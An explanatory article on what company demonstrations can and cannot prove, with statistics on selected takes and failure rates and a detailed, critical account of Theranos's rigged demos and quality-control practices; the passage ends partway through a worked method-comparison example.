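# Company demonstrations and independent evidence in medical technology, automation, brain implants and AI

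## What can a demonstration show, and what counts as independent evidence?

In a technology demonstration, a company shows its product, live or on film, and chooses the task, the setting and what the audience sees. Companies hold demonstrations to attract customers, investors and public trust, often years before anyone outside has tested the product. Most demonstrations do no harm, but people may risk their health or their lives because of what they saw in a demonstration of a medical device or vehicle. Several famous ones were misleading, including those of the American start-up Theranos's blood tests and Tesla's 2016 film of a car driving itself. Makers of brain implants and AI systems now introduce their products in much the same way. To judge their claims, readers need to know what a demonstration can establish even when everyone is honest, and what evidence has to come from outside the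 company.

### What a single success proves

Suppose a company shows a robot clearing the dishes from a table, and nothing is faked. The audience then knows that the robot can clear a table, in the limited sense that it has done so once. That one success is enough to refute any experts who believed no machine could do it, even if the robot fails every later attempt.

The audience does not know how often the robot succeeds, with whose dishes, or in what sort of kitchen, which are the main things a buyer cares about. *Theatres of Failure* (Perriam, 2018), a thesis about public demonstrations of things going wrong, retells a case from the sociologist Francisca Grommé. A Dutch bus station tried out microphones meant to detect aggression and raise an alarm in the control room. A salesman who shouted at them would presumably have set off the alarm every time. In daily use the microphones also reacted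 to harmless noises, so the staff wasted time on false alarms and watched their camera screens less. Eventually they tinkered with the equipment to keep it quiet. A security system also has to stay silent when nothing is wrong, which a staged demonstration is unlikely to test.

### Experiments and displays of virtuosity

In a 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays of virtuosity. The people running an experiment do not know how it will turn out, and the result may disappoint them. A display of virtuosity is a rehearsed performance by people who have already mastered what they are showing and expect it to go well. The two can look identical to an audience. Stark and Marres, in *Put to the Test*, define a test as an orchestrated attempt to reveal potentially unknown properties of something. By that definition,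 a display of virtuosity is hardly a test, at least for the people giving it.

Collins's example was a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, which made the public uneasy. On 17 July 1984, at a test track near Melton Mowbray, the board ran a driverless diesel train into one of these flasks at 100 miles per hour while millions watched on television. The whole train weighed 239 tons, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. The pressure inside the flask was 100 pounds per square inch and fell by 0.29 pounds per square inch, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). Straight afterwards, the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if people were not convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything" (quoted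 in Collins and Pinch, *Crash!*, 2002).

The engineers had much less reason than the viewers to feel suspense. They had spent about four years working up from basic principles, with more than a hundred tests on components, model flasks and other pieces, and had also dropped a full-sized flask. In its brochure for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the CEGB stated that it had arranged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, remark that people remember the crash better than the rest of the programme, though most of what anyone learned about the flask probably came from the tests that hardly anybody watched.

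The crash showed only that this flask survived this collision. Experts could disagree about whether a flask would survive a real accident, which might involve a different angle of impact or a long fire in a tunnel, and the television audience had no means of settling the question. Räisänen (2025), in *Making a show of it*, a study of government technology events, writes that the central difficulty in Collins's account is that the people the organisers want to convince lack the resources to judge. Collins's remedy was for the different groups among the public to have their own experts examine the demonstration for them.

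The outcome of a public event can also be uncertain. Collins and Pinch pair the train with another 1984 crash, in which American officials deliberately flew a remotely piloted airliner into the ground. The officials hoped an additive in its kerosene would prevent a fireball, but the airliner burned. An organiser who risks a public failure like that is running something much closer to an experiment than the CEGB was.

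Finding something out and showing it to others were separate steps long before television. *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England* (Shapin, 1988) describes the houses of Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke as places for trying, showing and discussing experiments, with the showing coming after the trying. Wally Smith, who studied software demonstrations, calls the result "a presentable copy of the messy private experiment" (quoted in Perriam). The copy mainly leaves out the mess, including the failures.

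### Honest reasons to demonstrate

Rehearsing a demonstration does not make it dishonest. A developer with an unfinished product has to show people something, if only to find out whether they want the product. *Working Artefacts* (Suchman, Trigg and Blomberg, 2002) treats the prototype as a way to align the developers' interests and working practices with those of the technology's future users. A prototype has to be familiar enough that users understand it and new enough to be worth their trouble. At MIT's Media Lab, where the saying was "demo or die", the researcher danah boyd took turns showing projects to visitors, some of whom arrived without warning. Perriam reports that boyd came to think of the demonstration as a prop for changing how a visitor saw the world. Reliability figures would have been irrelevant to that purpose.

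Money is another reason. *Shifting in and out of context* studied a publicly funded group developing automated video surveillance and found that the researchers used theatrical practices to present their work to the funding body as applicable. Funders and investors have to decide before a product is finished, so what they see is unfinished, which is a problem only if they do not realise it.

A company can leave the same thing out of a demonstration to protect a trade secret or to hide a defect, and a visitor has no way of telling which. Catelijne Coopmans worked inside a medical imaging company that was selling mammography software at conferences. In Perriam's summary, the staff tailored demonstrations to each visitor, showing enough to interest a hospital but less to a competitor who might copy the software. That seems reasonable, but the staff also adjusted demonstrations to conceal features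 that did not yet exist or that the company was not happy with.

Smith responds to such worries by arguing that audiences are not so naive. When a vacuum-cleaner salesman runs his machine over a customer's carpet, both know that he is not there to clean it, and they share an understanding of what is artificial. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the customer knowing roughly which parts are artificial, and customers often don't know this when the technology is unfamiliar.

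### How far a demonstration can depart from ordinary use

A demonstration is *curated* when the output is real but the company has, without telling the audience, selected it, shortened it or produced it under favourable conditions. It is *staged* when the company arranges it to make the audience believe the product is doing something it is not. The table ranks six departures from ordinary use by how much of what the audience saw came from the product, assuming the audience does not know about the departure.

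| Departure | What the company does | What remains true of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable conditions | Picks an easy task, a familiar room, good light | It did this, in this place |
| Selected takes | Repeats the run and releases a good one | It did this at least once |
| Editing | Cuts out pauses, retries or failures | It did the parts on screen, perhaps never in one go |
| Undisclosed human help | Has a person steer, correct or answer out of sight | It can do this with a person's help |
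| Substitution | Has another device do the work | Nothing, though some device can do it |
| Simulation | Presents images or data that no working device produced | Nothing |

Curation covers favourable conditions, selected takes and most editing, while staging covers human help, substitution, simulation and any cut that hides an intervention to prevent failure. Tesla's film involved selected takes, among other things, and Theranos relied partly on substitution. Much milder cases are common. *The first bite*, a study of the public tasting of a laboratory-grown burger, reports that another burger was cooked the day before for the publicity images, and that very few people at the tasting ate any of the one on show. The tasting was carefully controlled, even though the burger was real.

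A demonstration's place in the ranking does not show how much harm it does. People accept a clearly labelled simulation, but a genuine film of the best of a thousand attempts could mislead a buyer more than one small intervention by a hidden operator. Audiences also sometimes disagree about where a performance belongs in the ranking. Räisänen notes that people have called Steve Jobs's presentation of the first iPhone both a trick and a success.

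### The arithmetic of selected takes

Selection does more damage than intuition suggests, and it is easy to calculate how much. Take a car that has to complete 20 manoeuvres on a filmed route, and suppose that it gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of a clean run is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So the car fails somewhere on nearly two runs out of three, and nobody would want to ride in it. But the company needs only one good film. If *p* is the chance of a clean run and *n* is the number of takes, the chance of at least one clean run is

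1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.36 and five takes this comes to 89%. An afternoon's filming will probably do.

A less reliable car can produce the same film, but it needs more takes. If each manoeuvre succeeds 90% of the time, a clean run has a 12% chance, and the company needs 17 takes for the same 89% chance of getting one. At 80% per manoeuvre, the chance of a clean run falls to just over 1%, and the company needs about 190 takes. At ten minutes per take, that is about 32 hours of driving, which is not much for a company trying to impress investors.

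The missing number is the denominator, the total number of attempts behind the reported successes. If the company announces a single run in advance and performs it live, a clean result is about 31 times as likely from the 95% car as from the 80% car, so a spectator learns a good deal from seeing one. If the company could have used up to 190 takes, a clean film is practically certain from the 95% car and 89% likely from the 80% car. That makes it only about 1.1 times as likely from the better car, so the film is almost useless for telling the two apart. A live demonstration with one attempt therefore deserves more credit than people sometimes give it, provided the audience knows there was only one.

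Even if a product never fails in a demonstration and nobody hides anything, its true failure rate may be above zero. By the statisticians' rule of three, if something has not failed in *n* trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small, *f* is about 3/*n*. For example, if 300 parachutes all open, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of that type will fail, though most people would want a parachute to be more reliable than that.

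The approximation works well above about 30 trials. With fewer, one has to solve the equation exactly. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. A single success, which is what a demonstration usually provides, is compatible with a failure rate of 95%. Supporting a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

All of these figures assume that trials are independent, with the same chance of success each time, whatever happened in the others. Real products often violate this. For example, a car might handle every manoeuvre in dry weather and none in the rain, on a route where it rains one day in twenty. Its average success rate per manoeuvre is still 95%, but its chance of a clean run is now 95% instead of 36%, and twenty clean manoeuvres on a dry afternoon count as only one observation of the weather. Dependence can also work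 against the company. If the software cannot handle a particular junction, five takes are no better than one, and the company will have to change the route. If engineers adjust the car between takes, *p* rises, and the final film may show a car tuned only to that road. The rule of three has the same weakness, because three hundred successes with parachutes from one good batch are little evidence about the next batch.

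### Who chose, who ran, who saw, who could publish

Independent evidence means results from people who do not depend on the company, who choose the test cases and who are free to publish whatever they find. In practice, some results are more independent than others, and four questions are enough to judge how independent most results are.

A company can run a test honestly and still skew the result by choosing a route, patients or exam questions it has already mastered. The choice of respondents can skew a survey in the same way. Räisänen followed a Finnish government programme that was meant to build an AI system for recommending services to citizens. The system was never built, but the evaluators still declared the programme a success, mainly because of a questionnaire given to selected participants and allies. Most of these respondents agreed that concrete results were largely absent but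 felt that the work had been innovative. Different respondents might well have led to a different verdict.

The independence of a test depends partly on who ran it, because whoever operates the product can restart it, rephrase a request, or decide that an attempt did not count. An outsider who watches the company's staff do these things is still only an observer. Where scoring involves judgement, a good test is also blinded, meaning that the people who run or score it do not know which product they are judging.

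An outside laboratory that receives only the recordings a company chose to send can't work out how often the technology succeeds, because it doesn't know how many attempts were made. Someone watching a company's film has the same problem. The simplest protection is to fix the number of attempts before the test begins and then account for every one, including those that broke down halfway.

Independence depends partly on who controls publication. A company that can veto publication can select among whole studies, just as it can select among takes of a film. The same formula applies whether a firm commissions five studies or films five takes and releases only the best, but the study's report will look much more respectable than the film. In the nuclear flask test, the CEGB chose the collision, ran it and made the film about it. But its engineers also presented the whole programme in detail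 at a two-day seminar sponsored by two professional societies, which gave other engineers more to dispute than the television pictures.

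## How did Theranos make its blood tests appear to work?

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip instead of tubes from a vein. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani joined in 2009 and later became its president. In the autumn of 2013 the company began offering blood tests to the public at Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain. Juries later convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud. Their trials put many of the company's emails on the public record, so outsiders can reconstruct its demonstrations in unusual detail.

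A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). Appeals judges do not hear witnesses, so the facts in Judge Nguyen's opinion are the court's summary of the evidence from the trials. The briefs are argument, and each side's lawyers chose the evidence that suited them. The jurors at Holmes's trial did not have to state which alleged misstatements they found proven, so their verdict does not settle every dispute described here.

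### What Theranos claimed and what it had

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), Holmes and Balwani told investors that Theranos had built a single small analyser that could run any test a conventional laboratory ran, more accurately and from a finger prick. Holmes told the hedge fund PFM that the technology covered more than a thousand of the codes American doctors use to bill for tests. PFM sent two pages of questions to check its understanding and, by the government's account, was told that there were no limitations.

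A blood test needs an assay, which is the chemistry that reacts to the substance being tested for, and a machine to measure the reaction. The Edison was the only machine of its own that Theranos used on patients' blood. Nguyen writes that Theranos developed 300 assays for small samples during Holmes's time there but ran only twelve of them on the Edison. A list of hundreds of tests could therefore accurately describe the company's assays but be badly misleading about how many the Edison had run.

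Theranos ran the rest of its tests on analysers made by other companies. It had modified some of these to accept small samples from a finger prick, and it used unmodified ones to test blood drawn from a vein. Prosecutors say Theranos kept promising Walgreens that fewer than 10% of patients would need a vein draw, but never got the figure below 40%.

Figures from Holmes's lawyers and the government suggest that Theranos's own device, the Edison, produced under 1% of the company's patient results. The *Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2023) gives the total as 8 million or more. In 2016, after a federal inspection, Theranos voided every result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, which the government puts at 50,000 to 60,000. The estimate assumes that both figures are right and leaves out the last few months of 2013.

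### What happened to a visitor's blood

Theranos invited investors and other important guests to watch its technology at work. According to Nguyen's summary of what employees told the juries, staff put guests in a room with an Edison or a miniLab, a later Theranos device, and led them to believe that it was testing their blood. But the device was running a "null protocol", a program that operated the machine without analysing anything. Meanwhile, staff secretly ran some of the guests' samples on other manufacturers' machines.

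Theranos also had a "demo app" that hid failure messages from the people watching, according to *Theranos blood-test machine demos for VIPs rigged to hide any failures* (2022). In an email quoted by the website Prison Professors, a software developer told colleagues that the app "shields protocol failures from the client". Unlike the null protocol, which ran no test, the demo app let a device attempt a real test and hid any error from the guest. Atkins (2021), in *Theranos' Test Demo Hid Failures From Investors, Jury Told*, reported from the courtroom that staff had programmed the devices to hide failures "on at least one occasion", which leaves open how common it was.

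The best-documented example is from August 2013, the month before the Walgreens launch. The U.S. Attorney's Office argues that Holmes misled Walgreens executives by letting them believe that a Theranos device on display was testing their blood, when another company's machine tested it. Much of the evidence about the demonstrations came from Daniel Edlin, a college friend of Holmes's brother. *He took a job with his college buddy's sister, Elizabeth Holmes* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Edlin worked on the Walgreens partnership and organised tours as a senior product manager.

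Prosecutors also showed the jury *demo workflow* (Sivaraman, 2013), a chain of staff emails from 13 August. Nobody in the emails names the visitors, but the month and the procedure match the government's account of the Walgreens demonstration.

At 8.14 that morning Daniel Young, a Theranos vice president, sent thirteen colleagues a flow chart for handling the visitors' samples. The choice of tests depended on how much plasma, the liquid part of blood, they could recover from each finger prick. They would measure the fats in every sample. With more than 18 microlitres (millionths of a litre) of plasma they would also run fourteen chemistry tests, with 16 to 18 they would run eight, and with less than 16 they would run none.

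According to the chart, they also had to dilute the plasma 9.375 times, from 16 microlitres to 150. Presumably an analyser designed for tubes of blood from a vein needed that much liquid. Dilution makes accuracy harder, because the laboratory has to multiply the reading by 9.375 to calculate the original concentration, which also multiplies any fixed error in the reading by 9.375.

At 10.53 Edlin asked the team to stand by because finger pricks were about to begin. At 11.36 he wrote that there were six samples and asked colleagues to "meet in the lab for the hand off". He later told them to send their results to Young. At 1 p.m. one of them reported that they had "just started the Advia run of all samples". The Advia is a commercial analyser made by Siemens. Another team ran thyroid tests on all six samples.

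Theranos did test its visitors' blood, and the results may have been right. If they were, that would be evidence that the Advia and the staff's sample preparation were reliable. The laboratory run was a substitution in the earlier ranking of departures from ordinary use. A null protocol is closer to simulation, because a guest sees a machine that appears to be working while no test takes place.

This practice was probably routine by then. Earlier that month, Edlin wrote in another email quoted by Prison Professors that staff would most likely store the samples in a shipping container, "like the last meeting we had", and process them separately in the laboratory.

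A blood test is unusually easy to demonstrate in this way. Nobody can feel whether their potassium is 4.5 or 5.5, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car can see it hit a kerb. People also expect to wait for results, so a delay of several hours raises no suspicion. The finger prick was real, and it was the only part of the procedure a visitor could judge.

Theranos may also have staged its premises for a 2015 visit by Joe Biden, then vice president. Former employees, cited in a passage that the trade publication Dark Daily reprinted, said the company cleared out a room, had it repainted and lined the walls with miniLabs. Biden called the place "the laboratory of the future", but Theranos never used the miniLab to test patients.

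### How two conflicting results became one clean report

Sometimes the Theranos device did run the test in front of the visitor. This caused a different problem, which staff discussed in *Demo report coordination* (Edlin, 2013), an email chain about a demonstration in New York on 31 May 2013.

Edlin's team took about a drop of blood from the visitor, a woman in her fifties, put it in a cartridge and ran six infectious-disease tests on the spot. The machine stuck at 99% for several minutes and took 86 minutes in all, while staff disagreed about whether it should have taken 43 or 75. The team then tested more of her blood at the company's Palo Alto laboratory, on the same machine according to Edlin, and got different results.

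| Test | New York run | Palo Alto run | What the final report showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumps antibodies | Negative | Positive | Positive, listed once, among the metabolic tests |
| Measles antibodies | 42 units | Higher | "Positive" for both runs |
| Rubella antibodies | 6 units | Higher | "Positive" for both runs |
| HIV, Chagas disease, herpes (HSV-1) | Negative | Negative | Negative for both runs |

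"The discrepancy will be a problem," Holmes wrote. "We need to see if we can correct for it." Young thought the Palo Alto run was the accurate one because more than 90% of people of about fifty have mumps antibodies, and more than 95% of American women of that age have measles antibodies. He suspected that too little blood, a dilution mistake or a faulty cartridge had caused the New York result. He may well have been right about this woman, but his reasoning relied on how common the antibodies are, which he could have known without testing her blood.

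Young then suggested replacing the measles and rubella numbers with the word "Positive". He put the measles threshold at around 142 units, though he warned that this figure came from a small group and that there was no national standard. The New York reading was 42, well below that threshold, but the report still listed it as positive. With the numbers replaced and mumps moved to another section, the infectious-disease panels from the two runs agreed on every line.

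Young also asked Edlin to change some reference ranges, the limits within which a laboratory treats a result as normal. A new range for bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes, allowed him to drop the flag marking the woman's result as low. He wrote that a new range for calcium would not change the outcome but would show her result "to be closer to the reference range". Such changes can be legitimate, because some normal ranges differ by sex. The visitor at the previous demonstration had been a man, and Edlin had asked in advance whether any ranges needed adjusting. Young also had Edlin mark the woman's haemoglobin as low.

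The woman could check the report only against the "one thing" in her blood that she had said would be abnormal. Holmes passed her remark on to Young. Edlin replied that they had not told the woman which tests they would run, so they might not have tested for it. She therefore could not tell whether a result was missing because nobody had run the test or because somebody had removed the result.

During the demonstration, the device tested the same person's blood twice, which was rare, and gave opposite results for mumps. This disagreement was the most useful evidence the demonstration produced for anyone trying to judge the device. One pair of runs cannot establish an error rate, but it should have prompted more runs. The visitor received a document headed "Technology Demonstration" that did not show the disagreement.

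At Holmes's trial, prosecutors used a 2013 email to show that managers had told Edlin to change or remove results, according to CBS News' *Theranos Trial*. The jury also saw a 2015 exchange in which the media owner Rupert Murdoch, a Theranos investor, asked Holmes about a demonstration finger-prick test whose results he had never received.

### The drug companies' logos

Investors thought they had better evidence for trusting Theranos than a finger-prick demonstration. In April 2010 Holmes emailed Walgreens what she called "three independent due diligence reports" from the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Schering-Plough. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, she wrote that the reports followed the companies' "own technical validation". The reports were favourable and carried the companies' logos.

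Theranos had written the reports, and Holmes admitted when she testified that she had added the logos. Nguyen writes that representatives of the companies told the juries they had not independently validated the technology or authorised the use of their logos. The witness from Pfizer said that Theranos had given oblique, deflective or evasive answers to his technical questions, and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Prosecutors say Holmes also strengthened some of the conclusions shortly before sending the reports.

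Wade Miquelon, Walgreens' finance chief in 2010, testified that the research had impressed him. Fortune's *Theranos CEO Holmes faked pharma backing to lure Walgreens deal* (2021) reports that he had not noticed the misspelling in one document's logo, which read "Schering Plough Research Institure". The investor Daniel Mosley wrote that the most extensive evidence he had of the technology's reliability was a study prepared by Pfizer. Holmes was still sending out the reports in 2014.

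Holmes told the jury she had meant only to convey that the work was done in partnership with the companies. Her lawyers point out in the *Reply Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2023) that she shared the reports with the drug companies themselves, and that Schering-Plough received one bearing GlaxoSmithKline's logo as early as 2008. They also cite a 2008 document in which GlaxoSmithKline wrote that the system provided "quality data". This is fair evidence that Holmes did not consider the logos a forgery, but it does much less to explain the email to Walgreens in which she called the reports independent.

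The two sides also dispute an evaluation that Walgreens commissioned from Johns Hopkins University. Holmes's lawyers quote its conclusion that the technology was "novel and sound". The U.S. Attorney's Office replies that Johns Hopkins never validated the device and relied on information from Theranos. If so, the evaluation did not provide independent evidence about the device, even though outsiders carried it out.

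### The battlefield claims

Several investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe that American forces were using the device in the field, including on medical evacuation helicopters. General James Mattis had overseen American operations in the Middle East before joining Theranos's board. According to Nguyen's summary of his testimony, the armed forces had never used the Edison in the field, installed it on a medical helicopter or treated anyone on a battlefield with it.

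The device had some contact with the military. Edlin told the jury that Theranos had shipped a few devices to a base in the United States for preliminary evaluation, and that they could not run the tests the military needed. One device had also flown briefly in a non-medical helicopter in Africa. In December 2012, Edlin forwarded Holmes an email, *Approved IRB Protocol for Theranos LOE* (Edlin, 2012), in which an Air Force major had sent him the approved plan for a study. The major named one laboratory officer as the only person authorised to handle the device, which suggests research rather than treatment.

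Holmes's lawyers say the United States Africa Command deployed the device in 2012 and told her that it had "traveled well and functioned well". *AFRICOM training* (Young, 2012), an email to colleagues, provides some evidence that the hardware was durable. Young wrote that a device had run for 48 hours at 110 degrees Fahrenheit and completed 100 test programs in a row. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a breakdown rate of up to about 3% per program. Young did not mention accuracy, and a device can complete every program and still report the wrong potassium level.

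Some of Holmes's statements to investors were recorded. On a call in December 2013 she told them that Theranos had been "doing a lot of work for special operations command" in connection with missions in remote areas. Her lawyers argue in the *Reply Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes* that the recordings capture her talking about promising future uses, and that Mattis had recused himself from the company's military work. The words the appeals court quoted are vaguer than a claim to have treated soldiers, so the most serious allegation depends heavily on what investors remembered. The government answers that the jury heard Holmes make the claims herself on two recordings, and that a short flight in Africa was not what she described to investors.

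The government says Holmes told the investment fund PFM in December 2013 that Theranos had already earned more than $200 million from military and pharmaceutical work. The U.S. Attorney's Office puts the true figures at about $290,000 from military bodies and $9.6 million from drug companies, roughly a twentieth of the total she gave. The defence argues that PFM's projections contradict its manager's memory of the conversation.

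After the trial, the district judge found the evidence sufficient to convict without relying on the claims about drug companies or the military. He therefore found it unnecessary to decide the defence's objection that the prosecution's case on those claims had departed from the original charges.

### The defence's explanations

Edlin testified for the prosecution, but on cross-examination he agreed that he had never put forward information he thought was false, CBS News reports. According to Prison Professors, he saw the separate processing as a normal part of the work that let the laboratory's experts check the results before a visitor saw them. That is a sensible reason to send samples to a laboratory, and he may well have believed it, but it does not explain why a visitor should be shown a machine that is not analysing anything.

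In the *Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes*, Holmes's lawyers also give a commercial reason for the company's silence about the machines it used. They argue that getting other manufacturers' analysers to work with tiny samples was a valuable invention, which Theranos treated as a trade secret but disclosed to regulators. They add that Theranos did not hide its use of ordinary vein draws, since it mentioned them publicly and some Walgreens customers had them.

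Prosecutors accuse Holmes of making false statements about Theranos's testing. In 2014 she told a magazine reporter that Theranos did "not buy any analyzers from third parties", and she later sent the article to investors. PFM's managing partner had blood drawn from a vein at a Walgreens, and the government says Holmes and Balwani assured him that a Theranos device had still tested it. Theranos could legitimately have kept a method of handling small samples secret without making either statement. Trade secrecy also doesn't explain why the company failed to disclose its use of unmodified third-party machines, which contained no Theranos invention to protect.

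Holmes's main defence was that she sincerely believed Theranos had invented the machine she was describing, the miniLab, and was using other machines only until regulators approved it. The Edison mostly ran immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance, whereas Theranos designed the miniLab to handle four kinds of test, including general chemistry and cell counts. According to her lawyers, the company's scientists told her in 2010 that the miniLab could perform any test, and one called its abilities "fully equivalent" to a traditional laboratory's. Theranos submitted data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approved the system for a single herpes test in 2015.

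The U.S. Attorney's Office responds that several witnesses testified the miniLab never worked, even by 2016, and that the 2010 presentations described what it "will be capable" of. A defence witness who joined the board in 2016 conceded that even then it would have been inaccurate to say the device could run about 200 tests. Holmes's lawyers deny that she herself testified that it never worked, but they accept that Theranos was not using it on patients. The government says she told investors that Theranos was using it on patients.

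The disagreement is partly about the word "can" in a claim Holmes made on live television in October 2015, after newspaper reports had questioned the technology. She said that every test Theranos offered "can run on our proprietary device". Her lawyers could defend that as a sincere belief about what the miniLab was able to do, but when she said it, Theranos had already stopped using any device of its own on patients. Balwani told her in a private text message that he was worried about her comment that all finger-prick tests ran on "our technology".

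## What testing exposes a medical product that does not work as claimed?

Visitors who gave blood at a Theranos demonstration could not tell whether the results were right. Medical laboratories have much the same difficulty with every patient, because nobody knows the true answer in advance. They therefore check their accuracy by running samples whose value they already know, running samples whose value only an outside body knows, and testing one person's blood on two machines. All of these checks showed clear problems at Theranos, but mostly people inside the company saw the results.

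### Samples of known value

The everyday check is quality control. Before testing patients' samples, a technician runs a sample containing a known amount of the substance being measured, and the reading has to fall within an acceptable range. This range usually extends two standard deviations (a measure of how widely repeated readings scatter) either side of the expected value. If the readings follow a bell curve, a machine that works properly will still give a reading outside the range about once in 20 runs.

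A sound machine has a 5% chance of failing any one run, so a single failure means little. Two failures in a row are much more worrying, because the chance of that with a sound machine is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. Failures that aren't consecutive can also be informative, since a sound machine would fail five or more runs out of 20 only about 0.3% of the time.

Erika Cheung, who joined Theranos in 2013, ran these checks on the Edison. According to Nguyen, she testified that something was "causing one out of four failures of every single test", even when staff switched to a different device. That is five times the rate expected from a sound machine. That switching did not help also suggests a fault in the design rather than in one unit. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director at Theranos, testified that the Edison failed its checks notably more often than other equipment he knew.

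Cheung, a junior employee who stayed about six months, estimated her figure from her own work. Courthouse News reports that Holmes's lawyer suggested in his questions that she had seen only a small part of the company's operations, and that Holmes and others were trying to fix the errors with better protocols. Theranos also had a rule against testing patients on a device that had failed quality control. The rule would work well if a few bad devices caused most of the failures. If every device fails a quarter of the time, though, passing quality control does little to predict whether a device will work on the next run.

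### Deleting the failures

In November 2013 an Edison was failing its vitamin D checks, so Cheung could not run a patient's sample on it. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that Balwani called this "beyond unacceptable performance" in an email, and that Holmes asked whether staff could use a traditional machine instead. Then an employee left out some of the data so that the check appeared to pass, and the laboratory ran the patient's sample on the Edison.

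Cheung testified that staff often deleted data points, up to two out of six according to O'Brien. In KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*, Cheung describes the practice as "cherry-picking" with "no rules".

An invented example shows how much difference two deletions can make. Suppose each reading has a one in four chance of being badly wrong, and a run passes only if all six readings are good. The chance of passing is 0.75 to the sixth power, or 18%. If staff may delete up to two bad readings, the run passes whenever at least four are good, which happens 83% of the time even though the device is no more reliable.

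Cheung accepted that other laboratories sometimes discard an outlandish reading. This is not always wrong, but a laboratory needs to decide beforehand what counts as an outlier. Cheung said Theranos had no definition and no particular person to make the decision. In its letter *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, criticised Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, when the company had already been testing the public's blood for months. Theranos's data showed that it had run quality-control samples before that date, but the company did not explain how it had decided how many to run, how often, or what counted as a pass.

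Even when no results are deleted, quality control can miss errors if its limits are too wide. Limits set at two standard deviations widen as a machine's readings become more scattered, so a very erratic machine can pass with almost any reading. Stephen Master, a laboratory-medicine specialist hired by the prosecution, examined the company's records. In *Supplement to Expert Report of Stephen Master* (2021), he reports that the acceptable range for vitamin D sometimes ran from zero to the upper part of the normal range. For one week in April 2015, the limits for sodium were so wide that a reading could exceed the federal error limit and still pass, yet the sodium test failed twice that week.

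The way to avoid this is to decide first how much error is acceptable, whatever the machine can manage. Laboratories call this the total allowable error, and they compare it with the machine's performance by calculating a sigma score:

sigma = (allowable error − bias) / CV

Here the bias is the machine's average error, and the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average reading. The score is the number of standard deviations between the machine's average reading and the acceptable limit. Specialists call a score above 4 good and a score below 2 unacceptable.

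Master calculated a score of 1.00 for low levels of hCG, the hormone that pregnancy tests measure. With a margin of only one standard deviation, at least one result in six would exceed the allowable error. Eleven of the twelve Edison tests scored below 2 in at least one of his calculations. His report is one side's expert evidence, not a court finding, but the data came from Theranos. Of the 18 tests he discussed, he thought calcium and chloride could be acceptable for patients, though neither ran on the Edison.

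### Samples from an outside body

A laboratory chooses its own control samples and can set generous limits, so it also has to take part in proficiency testing. According to McGinn's *Startup Ethics* (2022), an accredited agency sends the laboratory samples three times a year without revealing what they contain. The laboratory tests them with its usual technology and returns the results, which the agency compares with those of other laboratories. The laboratory needs a score of at least 80% to pass.

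Pandori testified that Theranos ran these samples on other companies' machines while using the Edison for patients. The agency therefore could have learned nothing about the Edison from a good score. When staff ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, the results differed enough to make Pandori doubt the Edison's accuracy.

Proficiency testing can be difficult to apply to an unusual machine, because testing agencies often compare a laboratory's results with those from laboratories using the same equipment. Theranos said it had no such peers for one commercial analyser it used to measure troponin, a protein that helps doctors diagnose heart attacks. CMS replied that Theranos should have compared its results with those of all participants. By that standard, four of its five troponin results in one 2014 round were unacceptable. CMS wrote that Theranos appeared to have gone through the averages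 of all the groups to arrive at an acceptable range for its own samples.

Theranos also had a lenient rule for approving its own tests. A common standard is that the bias plus two coefficients of variation should fit within the allowable error, but Theranos added only one. About 16% of readings fall more than one standard deviation from the mean in a given direction, so if 15 tests all performed right at the company's limit, two or three would exceed the allowable error in each round of proficiency testing.

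### One person's blood on two machines

Control and proficiency samples differ from patients' blood. Adam Rosendorff, another former Theranos laboratory director, testified that red blood cells burst more often in finger-prick samples than in blood from a vein. The contents of burst cells can distort the result. A machine might therefore measure a control sample accurately and still give a wrong result for a patient.

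A method comparison can show whether a blood-testing machine works as claimed. In the simplest version, staff take blood from many people and test part of each sample on the new machine and part on an established one. To test the finger prick as well, they take blood from both the finger and a vein at nearly the same time.

The potassium readings below are invented, in millimoles per litre, and a real comparison would need many more people.

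| Person | Established machine | New machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.9 | +0.7 |
| C | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| D | 4.6 | 5.7 | +1.1 |
| E | 4.9 | 5.2 | +0.3 |

The differences add up to 2.0, so the average bias is 2.0 / 5 = 0.4. The new machine reads too high on average, which its makers could correct by subtracting 0.4 from every result. The scatter is harder to fix. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.5, and about 95% of differences should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

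0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.5 = −0.6 to +1.4

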